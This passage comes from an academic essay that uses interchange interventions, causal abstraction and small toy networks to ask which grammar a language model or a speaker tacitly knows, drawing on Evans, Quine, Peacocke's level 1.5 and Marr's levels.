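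Liu and Chen scored each detector by how often it rated a success that relied on a planted pathway as more suspicious than a genuine one, where guessing gives 0.5. For the pronouns, distance from the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing, because the successes that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to alter the answer through a planted pathway, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger one.

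Their own detector restricts each unit in later layers to the range it has in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway drove some units outside their normal range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A refinement that also considers combinations helped in some cases, but none of the detectors was reliable.

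DAS was good at finding the planted pathways. When these pathways drove units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes with pronouns came mostly from the pathways. With agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced the pronoun share from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Liu and Chen did not try the penalty on larger models.

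These figures show what DAS does when such pathways exist, not how common they are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps by standard methods relied on units outside their normal range. But the same check detected almost none of the planted pathways that kept each unit within its normal range, so it could have missed natural pathways of that kind.

Evans's condition gives more support to a downstream check than to a limit on distance. If a state explains why the network normally writes *are*, putting the network into that state should make it write *are* in the normal way. The sentence network still passes this check, because after the swap everything downstream is exactly as it would be for *Fb*.

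### Requiring that the network needs the state

Joshi and colleagues distinguish showing that a part of a network is sufficient to change its output from showing that the part is necessary. A successful swap shows only sufficiency. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the internal workings of models and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. One remedy they endorse is to also disable the part and see whether the behaviour disappears.

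This worked in the addition experiment, which showed that Llama hardly needs the plane that seemed to hold the carry, but it doesn't work for dormant directions. In the network that copies *x* through its third unit, the illusory direction gives equal weight to units 1 and 2. If we remove that direction from the hidden state (*x*, 0, *x*), we get (*x*/2, −*x*/2, *x*), and the output is 2 × (−*x*/2) + *x* = 0. The direction looks necessary because removing it activates the dormant unit, just as the swap did.

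The requirement is also stricter than Evans's condition. A network may have a general rule for agreement and a backup that takes over when the rule fails. Disabling the rule would then leave the network's verb forms unchanged, even though the rule explains how it ordinarily chooses them.

Joshi and colleagues also ask experimenters to say which hypotheses their evidence cannot separate. For instance, swapping names can't separate T2 from T3, since they agree about names. This requirement limits what an experimenter can claim, but it doesn't settle which maps to allow.

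### A map that does none of the work

Another proposal is that the map should only translate, not carry out steps of the algorithm. This explains what is wrong with the circuit that Geiger and colleagues redescribed, where only the map computed whether the second pair of objects matched.

It is hard to say when a map is computing. In another of Geiger and colleagues' examples, the network receives two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. One hidden unit holds *x*₁ − *x*₂ and another holds *x*₂ − *x*₁, with negative results again set to 0. The two units are equal only when the numbers match, in which case both are 0. The map therefore determines whether the numbers match by checking whether the two units are equal. The same check also gives the right answer when applied to the input, where the network has not yet compared anything. Swaps there succeed too, because they copy both numbers.

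The map has the same formula at the input and in the hidden layer, so the difference must be in the network. In the hidden layer, the pairs (3, 3) and (5, 5) produce the same activations, 0 and 0. At the input, they have nothing in common until the map compares them. This suggests a requirement, drawn directly from Evans, that inputs the algorithm treats alike must share a state *before* the map translates them. Davies's condition of syntactic structure requires much the same thing.

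The shared state can be just part of a pattern of activation. In the network that adds *-s*, *I* and *she* share only a position along the direction for number, and this is enough for the later computation. The sentence network also has a direction along which the ten sentences with *a* share a position, but it has one for any other ten sentences too, because with as many directions as sentences, some direction will fit any grouping. The requirement is therefore useful only if new sentences must also share the state.

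In the table, an *arbitrary map* is one like the table for the sentence network, and a *computed variable* is one that the map itself computes.

| Requirement | Arbitrary map | Dormant direction | Parasite feature | Computed variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a control task | Yes, but it may also reject genuine variables | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Keep the map simple | Yes, if it must not grow with the number of sentences | No | No | Sometimes |
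| Succeed on new words and sentences | Usually | No | No | No |
| Stay close to natural hidden states | No | Not reliably | Not reliably | No |
| Produce normal activity downstream | No | Yes, if single units leave their normal range | No | No |
| Show that the network needs the state | No | Not reliably | Sometimes | No |
| Find a shared state before the map translates it | Yes, if new sentences must share it | No | No | Yes |

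## When several grammars pass the same intervention test

Even if researchers agree on which alignment maps to allow, a network may pass the interchange test for several algorithms, because limits on maps restrict how we look for a variable but leave the choice of variables open. If two extensionally equivalent grammars both pass, we face Quine's question again, although we now have full access to the system's internals.

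### An exhaustive search in small networks

Nobody can try every algorithm on a language model, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough that they could come close to trying them all. The main task was "exclusive or", in which the network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. We can read this as detecting agreement errors, with one input recording whether the subject is plural and the other whether the verb is. "The keys is" and "The key are" contain errors because exactly one of the subject and verb is plural.

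Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two directions. Starting from the network, they listed its *circuits*, meaning subsets of its units and connections, and kept those that still solved the task with everything else deleted. They then looked for ways to assign each remaining unit a logical operation, such as "and", that fitted its activations. Starting from the algorithms, they took formulas for the task and searched for groups of units that could stand for the formulas' intermediate steps with an IIA of 100%.

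In a network with two hidden layers of three units, 85 circuits each solved the task alone. Each had an average of 536 possible assignments of the operations, for 45,543 explanations in all. The other search covered only two algorithms and found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each.

The larger number is the less worrying one. An assignment of operations only had to fit the activations that ordinary inputs produce, which is the kind of evidence a probe gives. The interchange test is stricter, as another network of the same size shows. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for the task and found that four of them passed. In terms of agreement, a sentence contains an error if:

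| Formula | Condition for an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least one is plural, and not both are |
| 2 | It is not the case that both are plural or neither is |
| 39 | The condition in formula 2 holds, and at least one is plural |
| 40 | It is not the case that both are plural or neither is, or that neither is |

These four formulas express only two algorithms. Formulas 1 and 2 align with the same units. Under formula 1, a unit records whether at least one word is plural, and under formula 2, it records whether neither is, so the two differ only in which activations they call "yes". Formulas 39 and 40 are related in the same way. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) proves more generally that two abstractions that group a network's states identically differ only in the names they give to the groups. One of the two algorithms repeats a check that cannot change the answer.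 The original 56 formulas also include such duplicates, but the test clearly excluded most of the candidates.

The number of perfect alignments grows quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Many of these alignments place the same algorithm in different units, so they differ in where the rule is but not in which rule it is. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of alignments, though only up to four operations. Language models are far larger than these networks, which suggests more alignments, but they also learn far more tasks, which suggests fewer. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish in large models would have to show why.

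### Why swaps cannot separate T2 from T3

T2 has a separate rule for combining names with predicates, while T3 builds that rule into each predicate axiom. If the base is *Fa* ("John is bald"), the source is *Gb* ("Harry is happy") and we swap the name, T2 combines Harry with baldness and T3 applies its axiom for *F* to Harry, so both predict "Harry is bald". If we swap the predicate instead, both predict "John is happy". The two theories make the same predictions for all 10,000 pairs of sentences.

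More pairs or a better alignment map would not help, because T2's rule of combination is the same for all 100 sentences and no source can supply a different one. In general, swaps cannot test for a part of a grammar that is the same for every input.

To separate the theories, we have to change the rule itself. Suppose two networks interpret Evans's language, and their output has separate parts for the person, the property and the time, which is always the present. In the *T2 network*, one connection sets the time for every sentence, while in the *T3 network*, the unit for each predicate has its own connection to the time. We now change a connection so that it sets the time to yesterday.

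| Intervention | T2 network | T3 network |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the name from *Gb* into *Fa* | Harry is bald | Harry is bald |
| Swap the predicate from *Gb* into *Fa* | John is happy | John is happy |
| Change one connection that sets the time | All 100 sentences are about yesterday | The ten sentences with one predicate are about yesterday |

An edit that changes all 100 sentences does not establish T2 by itself. Every sentence in the T3 network also passes through the output units, so reversing what the unit for time stands for would change all 100 there too. The experimenter needs sentences that use the same output units but not the rule being tested. Evans's language has none, but English does. An edit to the rule that couples a name with an adjective should not affect "Harry met John", but an edit to the output should. An edit that changes ten sentences does not establish T3 either,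 because, as with a speaker's revisions, it may affect only what *F* means. The evidence for T3 would be that no single change before the output affects all 100.

Grammar raises the same problem. A network might have one rule that adds *-s* to any verb after a third-person singular subject, or a separate rule for each verb. Giving *she* the number of *they* changes *walks* to *walk* and *runs* to *run* in either case. An experimenter could edit the weights until the network writes *walk* after *she*, and then check whether it also writes *run* after *she*, which would suggest a single rule. So there can be a fact about which of two equivalent grammars guides a network even when every swap gives the same result for both.

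### Coarser and finer descriptions

Some rival grammars describe the same process at different levels of detail. The word network, which has a unit for each name and each predicate, passes the test for both T2 and T1. T1 has only one variable, the sentence, which we can align with all 20 units. If we copy all their values from *Gb* to *Fa*, the network outputs "Harry is happy", as T1 predicts.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call an algorithm of this kind *trivial* because it specifies no intermediate steps. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, then aligned several algorithms with each of its layers. One algorithm had the total as its only variable, and it passed perfectly in every layer. But up to layer 4 the network still held the three numbers separately. The swaps succeeded there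 because copying all three numbers also copies their total.

The usual reply is that this indeterminacy is harmless. Two algorithms can both be true of the same network if each variable of the coarser one is a function of the finer one's variables, just as a map of the motorways is consistent with a map of every street. Quine's challenge can be answered for such a pair because nobody has to choose between them. The same is true of algorithms that differ only in their labels.

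The reply needs a qualification before it applies to tacit knowledge. T1 is a correct coarse description of the word network, but the network does not tacitly know T1, because it lacks the 100 separate states that this would require. Passing the test is therefore not enough, and the experimenter should look for the most detailed theory that passes.

That advice also has a limit because, as Pîslar and colleagues note, anyone can keep adding useless steps to an algorithm. A step with no effect on the output will pass the test if we align it with a part of the hidden state that also has no effect. Only steps that change the output in some of the swaps should count as detail.

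### Rivals with different intermediate variables

Each of Quine's two ways of dividing *ABC* has a unit that the other lacks, so neither is a finer version of the other. Algorithms can differ in the same way, and researchers can sometimes use interchange interventions to tell which one a network uses.

Here are two algorithms for detecting agreement errors. The *mismatch algorithm* works out whether only the subject is plural and whether only the verb is plural, and reports an error if either is the case. The *counting algorithm* works out whether at least one of them is plural and whether both are, and reports an error if at least one is but not both. Now take two networks with two hidden units each. With *S* = 1 for a plural subject, *V* = 1 for a plural verb, and negative results set to 0, the units are

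- in the *mismatch network*, *S* − *V* and *V* − *S*, with an error if their sum is above 0.5
- in the *counting network*, *S* + *V* and *S* + *V* − 1, with an error if the first minus twice the second is above 0.5

| Example | Mismatch network | Counting network | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key is | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | No |
| The keys is | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Yes |
| The key are | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Yes |
| The keys are | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | No |

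Each network passes every swap for the algorithm it is named after. Neither can pass every swap for the other algorithm in its hidden layer, whatever alignment map we use. In the counting network, "The keys is" and "The key are" produce the same hidden state. If we take the value of "only the subject is plural" from each and put it into "The key is", the mismatch algorithm predicts an error in the first case and none in the second. The network must give the same output both times, because the two sources have the same hidden state. The mismatch network fails the counting algorithm's swaps for a similar reason, since "The key is" and "The keys are" have the same hidden state but differ in whether at least one word is plural.

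The test works here because the hidden layer discards information that the wrong algorithm needs. Language models seem to keep nearly everything about their input, so with them the test has to limit the maps, for example to the rotations that let Sutter and colleagues tell their two trained networks apart. For rivals of this kind, then, interventions reduce Quine's challenge to an extent that depends on how much information the network discards and how strictly we limit the maps.

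Two such rivals can both pass at different places in a network, even after we have ruled out dormant directions and parasite features. We would then naturally conclude that the network performs both computations, as the network that learned modular addition did while it still had both memorised answers and a general method. Evans's condition allows more than one grammar to meet it. A speaker might have a common cause for each of two rules that give the same results, and it would then be a mistake to ask for *the* grammar that guides her.

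### Rules that hold for part of the inputs

A network can also follow one algorithm for some inputs and another for the rest. Pîslar and colleagues found that no algorithm except the trivial one fitted the middle layers of their adding network well. Among the algorithms that compute a partial sum, the best one added the first two numbers and then the third. They attribute its better fit to the order in which GPT-2 processes text, since the network can use the first number when it reaches the second, but not yet the third. Even this algorithm was only partly accurate, which suggested to them that the network was at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

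They therefore defined a *combined model*, which divides the inputs into groups and assigns each group its own algorithm. For example, it might start by adding the first two numbers if the first number is at most 3, start by adding the last two if it is between 4 and 6, and add everything in one step if it is larger. The *strength* of a combined model is the share of inputs that it assigns to a non-trivial algorithm. Assigning every input to the trivial algorithm gives a perfect IIA and a strength of zero.

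To form the groups, Pîslar and colleagues calculated the result of swapping between every pair of inputs. For each algorithm, they ranked the inputs by how well their swaps went and added them to a group until the next one would have lowered the average IIA below a chosen level. They kept the largest group, removed its inputs and repeated the procedure on the rest. On a second task, which asks whether expressions such as "not (not *X* and *Y*)" are true, single algorithms covered at most half of the 64 inputs if every swap had to succeed. Combinations covered 75%, and in one case 88%. When only 80% of the swaps had to succeed, single algorithms covered all the inputs, so combining them brought no advantage.

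English speakers plausibly have a mixed grammar of this sort, with a rule for *keys* and *students* and separate entries for *children* and *mice*. If a network does the same, neither a rule nor a list describes how it handles all nouns, and Evans's condition can hold for the regular ones alone. Quine's challenge can then be answered separately for regular and irregular nouns.

But this answer depends on how the inputs are grouped. Pîslar and colleagues grouped inputs whose swaps succeeded, so their procedure would find some groups even if the failures were scattered at random. A group with one input always passes, and a grammar with a group for every sentence is T1 again. The swaps that decide membership also stay within a group, so they do not show what happens when the base and source come from different groups. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) continues this line of work by searching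 for regions of the inputs where an algorithm fits perfectly. To support a claim about tacit knowledge, the experimenter should be able to say what the members of a region have in common, such as being regular nouns, and then predict the result for a noun that was not used to define the region.

### More interventions

If several algorithms pass the test, we can try more interventions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that some remain to be tried even after an algorithm has passed every interchange intervention. Passing them all requires the network and the algorithm to agree only on states assembled from what actual inputs produce, whereas constructive abstraction also requires agreement on states that no combination of inputs would produce.

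Those extra states are doubtful evidence about tacit knowledge, because a rival that fails only when we force the network into a state it could never otherwise reach may still describe how the network handles every sentence. Swapping two variables at once, from two different sources, is more useful, because two algorithms can give the same results when each variable is swapped separately but different results when both are swapped. Changes to the weights are the most useful, because they can separate T2 from T3 when no swap can.

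Méloux and colleagues also doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one candidate, and they ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more unit. T2 and T3 differ by one axiom, and that difference should not decide what a speaker knows. Méloux and colleagues think it more promising to require an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to give causal reasons for leaving any part out.

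They compare what may remain with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results for every experiment. Some equivalent grammars may be like that, but T2 and T3 are not, because an edit to the weights gives different results for them. Further interventions therefore reduce Quine's challenge, often by a great deal, but do not remove it, because we can construct new candidate grammars faster than we can test them.

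### The choice of variables

The remaining reply is that the investigator chooses the variables. An experiment can show whether a network responds to swaps as an algorithm predicts, but someone must first propose a variable such as "number" or "at least one is plural". Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to test, and their own search covered only formulas built from "and", "or" and "not". On this view, an explanation need only serve its purpose, and two that predict and control the network equally well are equally good.

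That may be enough for an engineer who wants to correct a model's verbs. Evans needs more, because he claimed that tacit knowledge consists in particular causes inside the speaker, and these do not depend on what we find useful. Our choice of variables also doesn't determine the results of the test. For example, we cannot make the mismatch algorithm pass in the counting network by choosing to look for it there.

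The investigator's choice does affect the form of the conclusion. A successful test can support T2 over T1, or T2 over T3, but it provides no evidence about a grammar that nobody has thought of. An experimenter who tests only the categories of school grammar is open to the criticism that Wright made of philosophers who took theirs from Frege. Quine asked what could favour one equivalent grammar over another. Interventions can do that for any two grammars that make different claims about causes, but we still have to find the right grammar to test, a problem that linguists share with everyone who tests theories against evidence.

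## Grammars that specify no procedure and Peacocke's level 1.5

Interchange interventions cannot test a grammar directly, even if it is the right one. They test an algorithm, in which some variables depend on others. A *competence grammar* describes which structures are well formed in a language and leaves open how anyone produces or recognises them. The experimenter therefore has to turn the grammar into a causal model first, and there is usually more than one way to do that.

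In the grammars for *very very tall*, the arrow in P → *very* P means "may consist of", although it looks like a step that turns one thing into two. The rule is equally true whether a speaker starts with the phrase and looks for its parts or starts with the parts and puts them together. *Constraint-based* grammars don't suggest steps, since they consist of conditions that a structure has to meet. *Grammar and Processing* (2023), a set of course slides from the University of Washington, presents a grammar of this kind and lists three things that grammar could help psychologists explain, namely how children acquire language, how speakers produce utterances, and how listeners understand them. Speakers and listeners do nearly opposite things, so a grammar that serves both cannot be a list of steps for either.

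### One rule, three directions

Take the rule that a subject and its verb share number. At least three tasks depend on it:

- *Predicting the verb*: after "The keys", choose *are* and not *is*. Here the number of the verb depends on the number of the subject.
- *Inferring the subject*: on hearing "The sheep are", conclude that there is more than one sheep. Here the number of the subject depends on the number of the verb.
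- *Judging a sentence*: reject "The keys is". Here neither number depends on the other, and the verdict depends on both.

With the theory of causal abstraction, we can say exactly what the rule leaves out. Geiger and colleagues treat the functions of a causal model as equations, and call a setting of the variables that satisfies them all a *solution*. The equation for a variable may include the variable itself. Let *S* be the number of the subject and *V* the number of the verb. The equation *S* = *S* is always true, so it allows *S* to be either singular or plural. Here are three causal models of agreement.

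| Model | Equations | Solutions | If we set *V* to plural | If we set *S* to plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject to verb | *S* = *S*, *V* = *S* | Both singular, or both plural | *S* can be either | *V* is plural |
| Verb to subject | *S* = *V*, *V* = *V* | Both singular, or both plural | *S* is plural | *V* can be either |
| Both ways | *S* = *V*, *V* = *S* | Both singular, or both plural | *S* is plural | *V* is plural |

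All three models have the same solutions, the combinations that the grammar allows. They differ only in what happens when we intervene, which the grammar does not specify. An experimenter who tests the subject-to-verb model therefore adds an assumption about the effects of interventions to the grammar, and if the network fails the test, that assumption may be at fault.

The model that works both ways looks like the most faithful translation, since it has no preferred direction. It is *cyclic*, meaning that each variable depends on the other. Geiger and colleagues allow cyclic models, and note that abstraction often creates cycles even when the original model had none. One of their examples is based on bubble sort, an algorithm that sorts a list by repeatedly exchanging neighbouring items. Their abstract version is a cyclic model in which every sorted list is a solution. It describes what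 makes a list sorted without describing a sequence of exchanges, much as a grammar describes well-formed sentences.

The cyclic version of agreement, however, does not work as a hypothesis about a language model. It implies that setting the verb to plural makes the subject plural. A model such as GPT-2 reads from left to right, so no change at the verb can affect its hidden states for *key*. It would fail this test however good its English was, and the failure would reflect only the direction in which it reads, which we already knew.

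### Reading derivations as causes

Davies's mirror constraint offers one way to make a grammar testable, by treating the theory's derivations as a guide to causes in the speaker. In a blog post, *Psychological and Computational Models of Sentence Processing*, the philosopher David Pereplyotchik applies a similar idea, which he traces to Davies, to the rules of syntax. On his account, a system *embodies* a grammar if it has a distinct causal mechanism for each rule, and that mechanism helps compute every syntactic structure to which the rule applies. Embodying a rule takes more than conforming to it, because a system can conform by any means that gives the right results. But it doesn't require representing the rule, since the mechanism could be part of the system's wiring and contain no statement of the rule.

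The proposal works for Evans's language because it depends on which axioms a derivation uses, not on their order. We can derive the truth condition of *Fa* by starting with either the name or the predicate, and the two proofs are equally good. A theorist who treated the lines of a proof as successive events in the speaker would therefore be relying on an arbitrary choice about how to write the proof.

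In the early 1980s, Berwick and Weinberg used the name *type transparency* for the hypothesis that the principles that describe a speaker's knowledge of language also adequately describe how the speaker uses that knowledge. They point out that one can interpret this more or less strictly. On the most literal interpretation, if a grammar derives a sentence by four transformations (operations that turn one structure into another), the speaker's mind performs four corresponding operations. Earlier psycholinguists had tested a consequence of this idea, the derivational theory of complexity, which says that sentences with longer derivations should be harder to process. Many of them took their results as evidence against transformations. But a mechanism that carries out four operations at once may be no slower than one that carries out a single operation, so the results counted at most against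 transformations together with the assumption that the mind performs them one after another.

A constraint-based grammar has no derivations. It has a single condition for agreement, so the mirror constraint requires only that a single state should help to explain how the speaker handles all combinations of subject and verb. This is a substantial claim, and one could test it by changing the weights of a network. But it specifies no intermediate variable and no direction, so an experimenter has nothing to swap in an interchange intervention.

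One might also object that the number of rules depends on notation. A grammarian can write agreement as one condition or as two, one for singular subjects and one for plural subjects, without changing the language. If the mirror constraint applies to the rules as written, it requires one state in the first case and two in the second. Davies can accept this, because the two formulations lead to different predictions. A speaker with two states might lose the plural half of the rule and keep the singular half, while a speaker with one state would lose both. But linguists often choose between such formulations for convenience, and they would have to treat the choice as a hypothesis about the brain.

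### Testing a parser that uses the grammar

Another approach is to add the missing procedure. A *parser* assigns a structure to a string of words, and a *generator* produces strings. Either procedure can serve as a causal model because its later steps depend on earlier ones.

Many parsers can use the same grammar. Pereplyotchik's *Psychosyntax* (2017) discusses several types, including *top-down* parsers, which start with the phrase they are trying to find, and *bottom-up* parsers, which start with the words. The table shows how a parser of each type could use the two-rule grammar (P → *tall* and P → *very* P) to parse *very very tall*. The top-down parser checks the next word before it chooses a rule.

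| Word | Top-down parser | Bottom-up parser |
|---|---|---|
| *very* | Applies P → *very* P and looks for another P | Stores the word |
| *very* | Applies P → *very* P and looks for another P | Stores the word |
| *tall* | Applies P → *tall* and finishes | Applies P → *tall*, then P → *very* P twice, and finishes |

Both parsers build the same structure, in which *very* combines with *very tall*, but they apply the rules in opposite orders. After two words, the top-down parser has applied a rule twice, while the bottom-up parser has only a list of words. A network whose hidden states hold a partly built phrase at that point could pass the interchange test for the top-down parser and fail it for the bottom-up parser. Another method, parsing as deduction, treats the rules as premises and tries to prove from them that the string is a phrase. The parser could go through the proof in either direction.

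Such an experiment tests the grammar and the parser together. If a network fails, a defender of the grammar can blame the parser and propose another. There are unlimited parsers to propose, so a grammar defended this way after every failure has not been tested.

A success is also ambiguous, because a parser can use one grammar to deliver the structures of another. Suppose a parser applies the two-rule grammar to *very very tall* and then regroups the result so that *very very* becomes a unit, as the four-rule grammar requires. Linguists say that the grammar in use *covers* the other one. An experimenter who intervened on the intermediate steps would find the two-rule grammar, while a linguist who studied the finished structures would find the four-rule grammar. Both findings would be accurate, but they would not establish which grammar the system knows.

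A third complication is that speakers make mistakes. People sometimes say "The key to the cabinets are", which is ungrammatical. In his doctoral thesis, *Representation and Rationality*, Kirsh (1983) describes two ways to understand Chomsky's claim that a model of actual speech contains a model of competence. On the first, the mind runs a program that would produce ideal speech given enough memory and time. On the second, the program contains a theory of ideal speech, but other processes interfere before the theory can take full effect. Both interpretations allow a speaker to know a rule and break it.

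An experimenter who applies a grammar to a network therefore has to decide how far the network may depart from it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats it as unsettled, for cognition in general, whether an algorithm must reproduce the ideal function exactly or can only approximate it because resources are limited. If some swaps of number fail, the network may know the rule and make occasional errors, as people do, or it may be using something else. Interference is a reasonable explanation if the failures occur mainly after phrases like "the key to the cabinets", where people also make errors, but not if they occur with particular nouns in the simplest sentences.

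### Testing what the procedures share

If the choice of parser is the problem, one could test only what all the suitable procedures have in common. This fits an influential view of competence theories. In *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, Clark holds that a competence model can specify far more than the function a system computes, but is always more abstract than any particular algorithm. Its point is to pick out a class of equivalent algorithms so that we can see what they share.

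A procedure for agreement might predict verbs, infer the number of subjects or judge whether sentences are grammatical, but in each case it has to distinguish singular from plural and treat *keys* and *students* alike. A test of these shared features would test the grammar without depending on a guess about the direction of processing.

It is difficult to say which procedures belong to the class. If it includes every procedure that delivers the grammar's results, then for Evans's language it includes both the word network, which has a unit for each name and predicate, and the sentence network, which has a unit for each sentence. These networks share only their inputs and outputs, so there is nothing left to test by intervention, and we face the same problem as with Quine's schoolboys. If the class includes only the procedures that *use* the grammar's rules, it excludes the sentence network,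 but to apply this criterion we have to know what it is for a procedure to use a rule, which was the original question.

One response is to give up the idea that a grammar describes causes. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, point out that good scientific models often leave causes out. Kepler's model of the solar system describes how the planets move but not the forces that move them. Biologists can work out the rules of the honey bee's dance, which indicates the direction and distance of food, without knowing how bees produce it. A grammar that leaves out causes can still be true of English. But tacit knowledge is supposed to explain what speakers say, so anyone who attributes it to a speaker or a network needs more than a true description of the language.

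### Marr's three levels

Peacocke's answer is to describe a speaker more abstractly than an algorithm does and less abstractly than a list of inputs and outputs does. He framed it in terms of a scheme that David Marr set out in his book *Vision* (1982). According to *Marr's computational level and delineating phenomena*, Marr thought that neuroscientists had become preoccupied with the components of the visual system, such as the properties of individual cells, and he wanted to place this work within an account of what the system is for. He distinguished three levels:

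- At the *computational* level, we describe the task, for example adding two numbers.
- At the *algorithmic* level, we describe how the system represents its inputs and outputs and which steps lead from one to the other. In decimal notation, 5 + 6 takes one column and gives 11. In binary notation, the same sum is 101 + 110, which takes three columns and gives 1011.
- At the *implementational* level, we describe the physical parts that carry out the steps, such as transistors or nerve cells.

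It is unclear whether grammar belongs at Marr's computational level. Marr said that Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance had inspired his distinction between levels, but the blog post *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels* argues that the two distinctions are different, and calls Marr's "a mess". Philosophers also disagree about what the computational level is. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) list several interpretations: that it states the phenomenon that the other levels explain, that it is an incomplete sketch of a mechanism, and that it describes an idealised competence.

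If Marr's computational level describes only which outputs go with which inputs, it cannot distinguish T1 from T2, which give the same truth condition for every sentence. The algorithmic level can distinguish them, but it also distinguishes the top-down parser from the bottom-up parser, which use the same two rules. A claim that someone knows a grammar should distinguish T1 from T2 but not one parser from the other, so it fits neither of Marr's levels.

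### Level 1.5

In *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, Peacocke (1986) proposed a level of explanation, level 1.5, between the computational level (level 1) and the algorithmic level (level 2). An explanation at level 1.5 states what information a mechanism draws on, but not the steps by which the mechanism uses it. In his 1989 essay "When Is a Grammar Psychologically Real?", Peacocke used the idea as a criterion for grammars. Roughly, a rule is psychologically real for a speaker if the mechanism that produces her understanding of sentences draws on the information that the rule states.

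A speaker could understand the sentences of Evans's language by any of these three procedures. The first finds the bearer of the name, then the property that goes with the predicate, and combines them. The second finds the property before the bearer. The third looks up the whole sentence in a list.

| Level | Name first | Predicate first | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the function | Gives the truth condition of each sentence | The same function | The same function |
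| 1.5: the information | 20 facts about words and a rule for combining them | The same information | 100 facts about sentences |
| 2: the steps | Name, predicate, combination | Predicate, name, combination | Look up the sentence |

Level 1.5 makes the distinction that a theory of tacit knowledge needs. At this level, the procedure that starts with the name and the one that starts with the predicate count as two ways to use T2, and the list counts as T1.

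Level 1.5 can also unite procedures that have different functions. Predicting a verb, inferring the number of a subject and judging a sentence take different inputs and give different outputs, so they are unrelated at level 1. But all three can draw on the information that a subject and its verb agree in number. The grammar has no direction because information has none, and each procedure adds the direction its task requires.

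We then need to say what it is for a mechanism to *draw on* information. A rule may be true of a system that makes no use of the information it states, just as equations can describe the path of a cyclist who doesn't use them. A mechanism may also contain information that it never uses. The list for Evans's language has ten entries about sentences with *a*, and anyone who examined them together could work out that *a* denotes John. The procedure never does this, because it looks up one entry at a time.

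If we changed a procedure that uses T2 so that it carried the information that *a* denotes Harry, it would interpret all ten sentences containing *a* as being about Harry. With the list, we would have to make ten separate changes to get the same result. On this interpretation, to draw on the information in a rule is to have a state that carries it and helps to explain all the responses the rule covers.

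That is very close to the common-cause condition. A defender of level 1.5 seems to need Evans's condition or something like it. If a system could draw on information spread over any number of states, it would be hard to explain why the list does not draw on the information that *a* denotes John, since its ten entries jointly contain it. Peacocke adds that the condition does not specify any steps, so a speaker can meet it for a grammar that describes no procedure.

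### Level 1.5 and causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues compare their subject with Marr's algorithmic level, which describes the processes that lead from input to output. But their notion of an algorithm is a little more abstract than a sequence of steps, because a causal model specifies which variables depend on which, not the order in which they are computed. The procedure that starts with the name and the one that starts with the predicate have the same causal model, in which the person and the property are independent variables and the truth condition depends on both. The two procedures therefore count as the same under causal abstraction, as they do at level 1.5. The two approaches give different results when procedures have different dependencies, as the table shows.

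| | Causal abstraction | Level 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate variables | The algorithm must name them, and the network must have a counterpart for each | None, only facts that the mechanism uses |
| Order | The algorithm fixes what depends on what | Left open |
| Location | The experimenter must pair each variable with a particular part of the network | Left open, though something in the mechanism must carry the information |
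| Rival grammars | Separates rivals whose variables respond differently to swaps | Separates rivals that state different information |

Intermediate variables matter most for experiments, because an interchange intervention can only test something that varies from sentence to sentence, as the variable Number does. The information that a subject and its verb share number does not vary, so these interventions can at best show how a network uses the subject's number. We have to infer from this what information connects that number to the verb.

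Level 1.5 easily separates T1 from T2, since facts about sentences differ from facts about words. T2 and T3 are harder to separate, because whether they state different information depends on whether one rule used for ten predicates counts as the same information as ten rules. Level 1.5 doesn't settle this without a further condition such as Evans's, which distinguishes the two theories by whether there is one state or ten.

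A network can meet the standard of causal abstraction and fail at level 1.5. The last section's network, which has a separate rule for each verb, passes every interchange intervention on number when tested against an algorithm with one general rule for *-s*. But if the network knows 1,000 verbs, it draws on 1,000 facts about them, and the general rule is only our summary of those facts.

The opposite case is the mismatch network from the last section, whose two hidden units record whether only the subject is plural and whether only the verb is. It responds in the same way to every plural subject and reports an error exactly when the subject and verb differ in number, so it seems to draw on the information that they should agree in number. We can test it against an algorithm that works out the subject's number and the verb's number and compares them. In the algorithm, copying the subject's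 number from "The keys are" (the source) into "The key is" (the base) should give a plural subject with a singular verb, which is an error. But in the network, both sentences produce the hidden state (0, 0), so no swap between them can change anything under any alignment map, and the network reports no error.

The failure shows that the hidden layer does not store the number of the subject. An experimenter who had tested only this algorithm, perhaps the most natural one for judging agreement, might have mistakenly concluded that the network lacks the rule.

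### Testing one rule in three tasks

Kirsh holds that a state of knowledge is more abstract than a part of a mechanism, because different parts of a system can call on the same knowledge in different ways. If he is right, a direct test of level 1.5 should use several tasks that need the same information and have different directions. For agreement, the tasks could be the ones we started with, and a language model could do them in response to prompts like these:

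- *Prediction*: "The keys to the cabinet", where the model should continue with *are*.
- *Inference*: "The sheep are in the barn. Is there one sheep or several?", where it should answer *several*.
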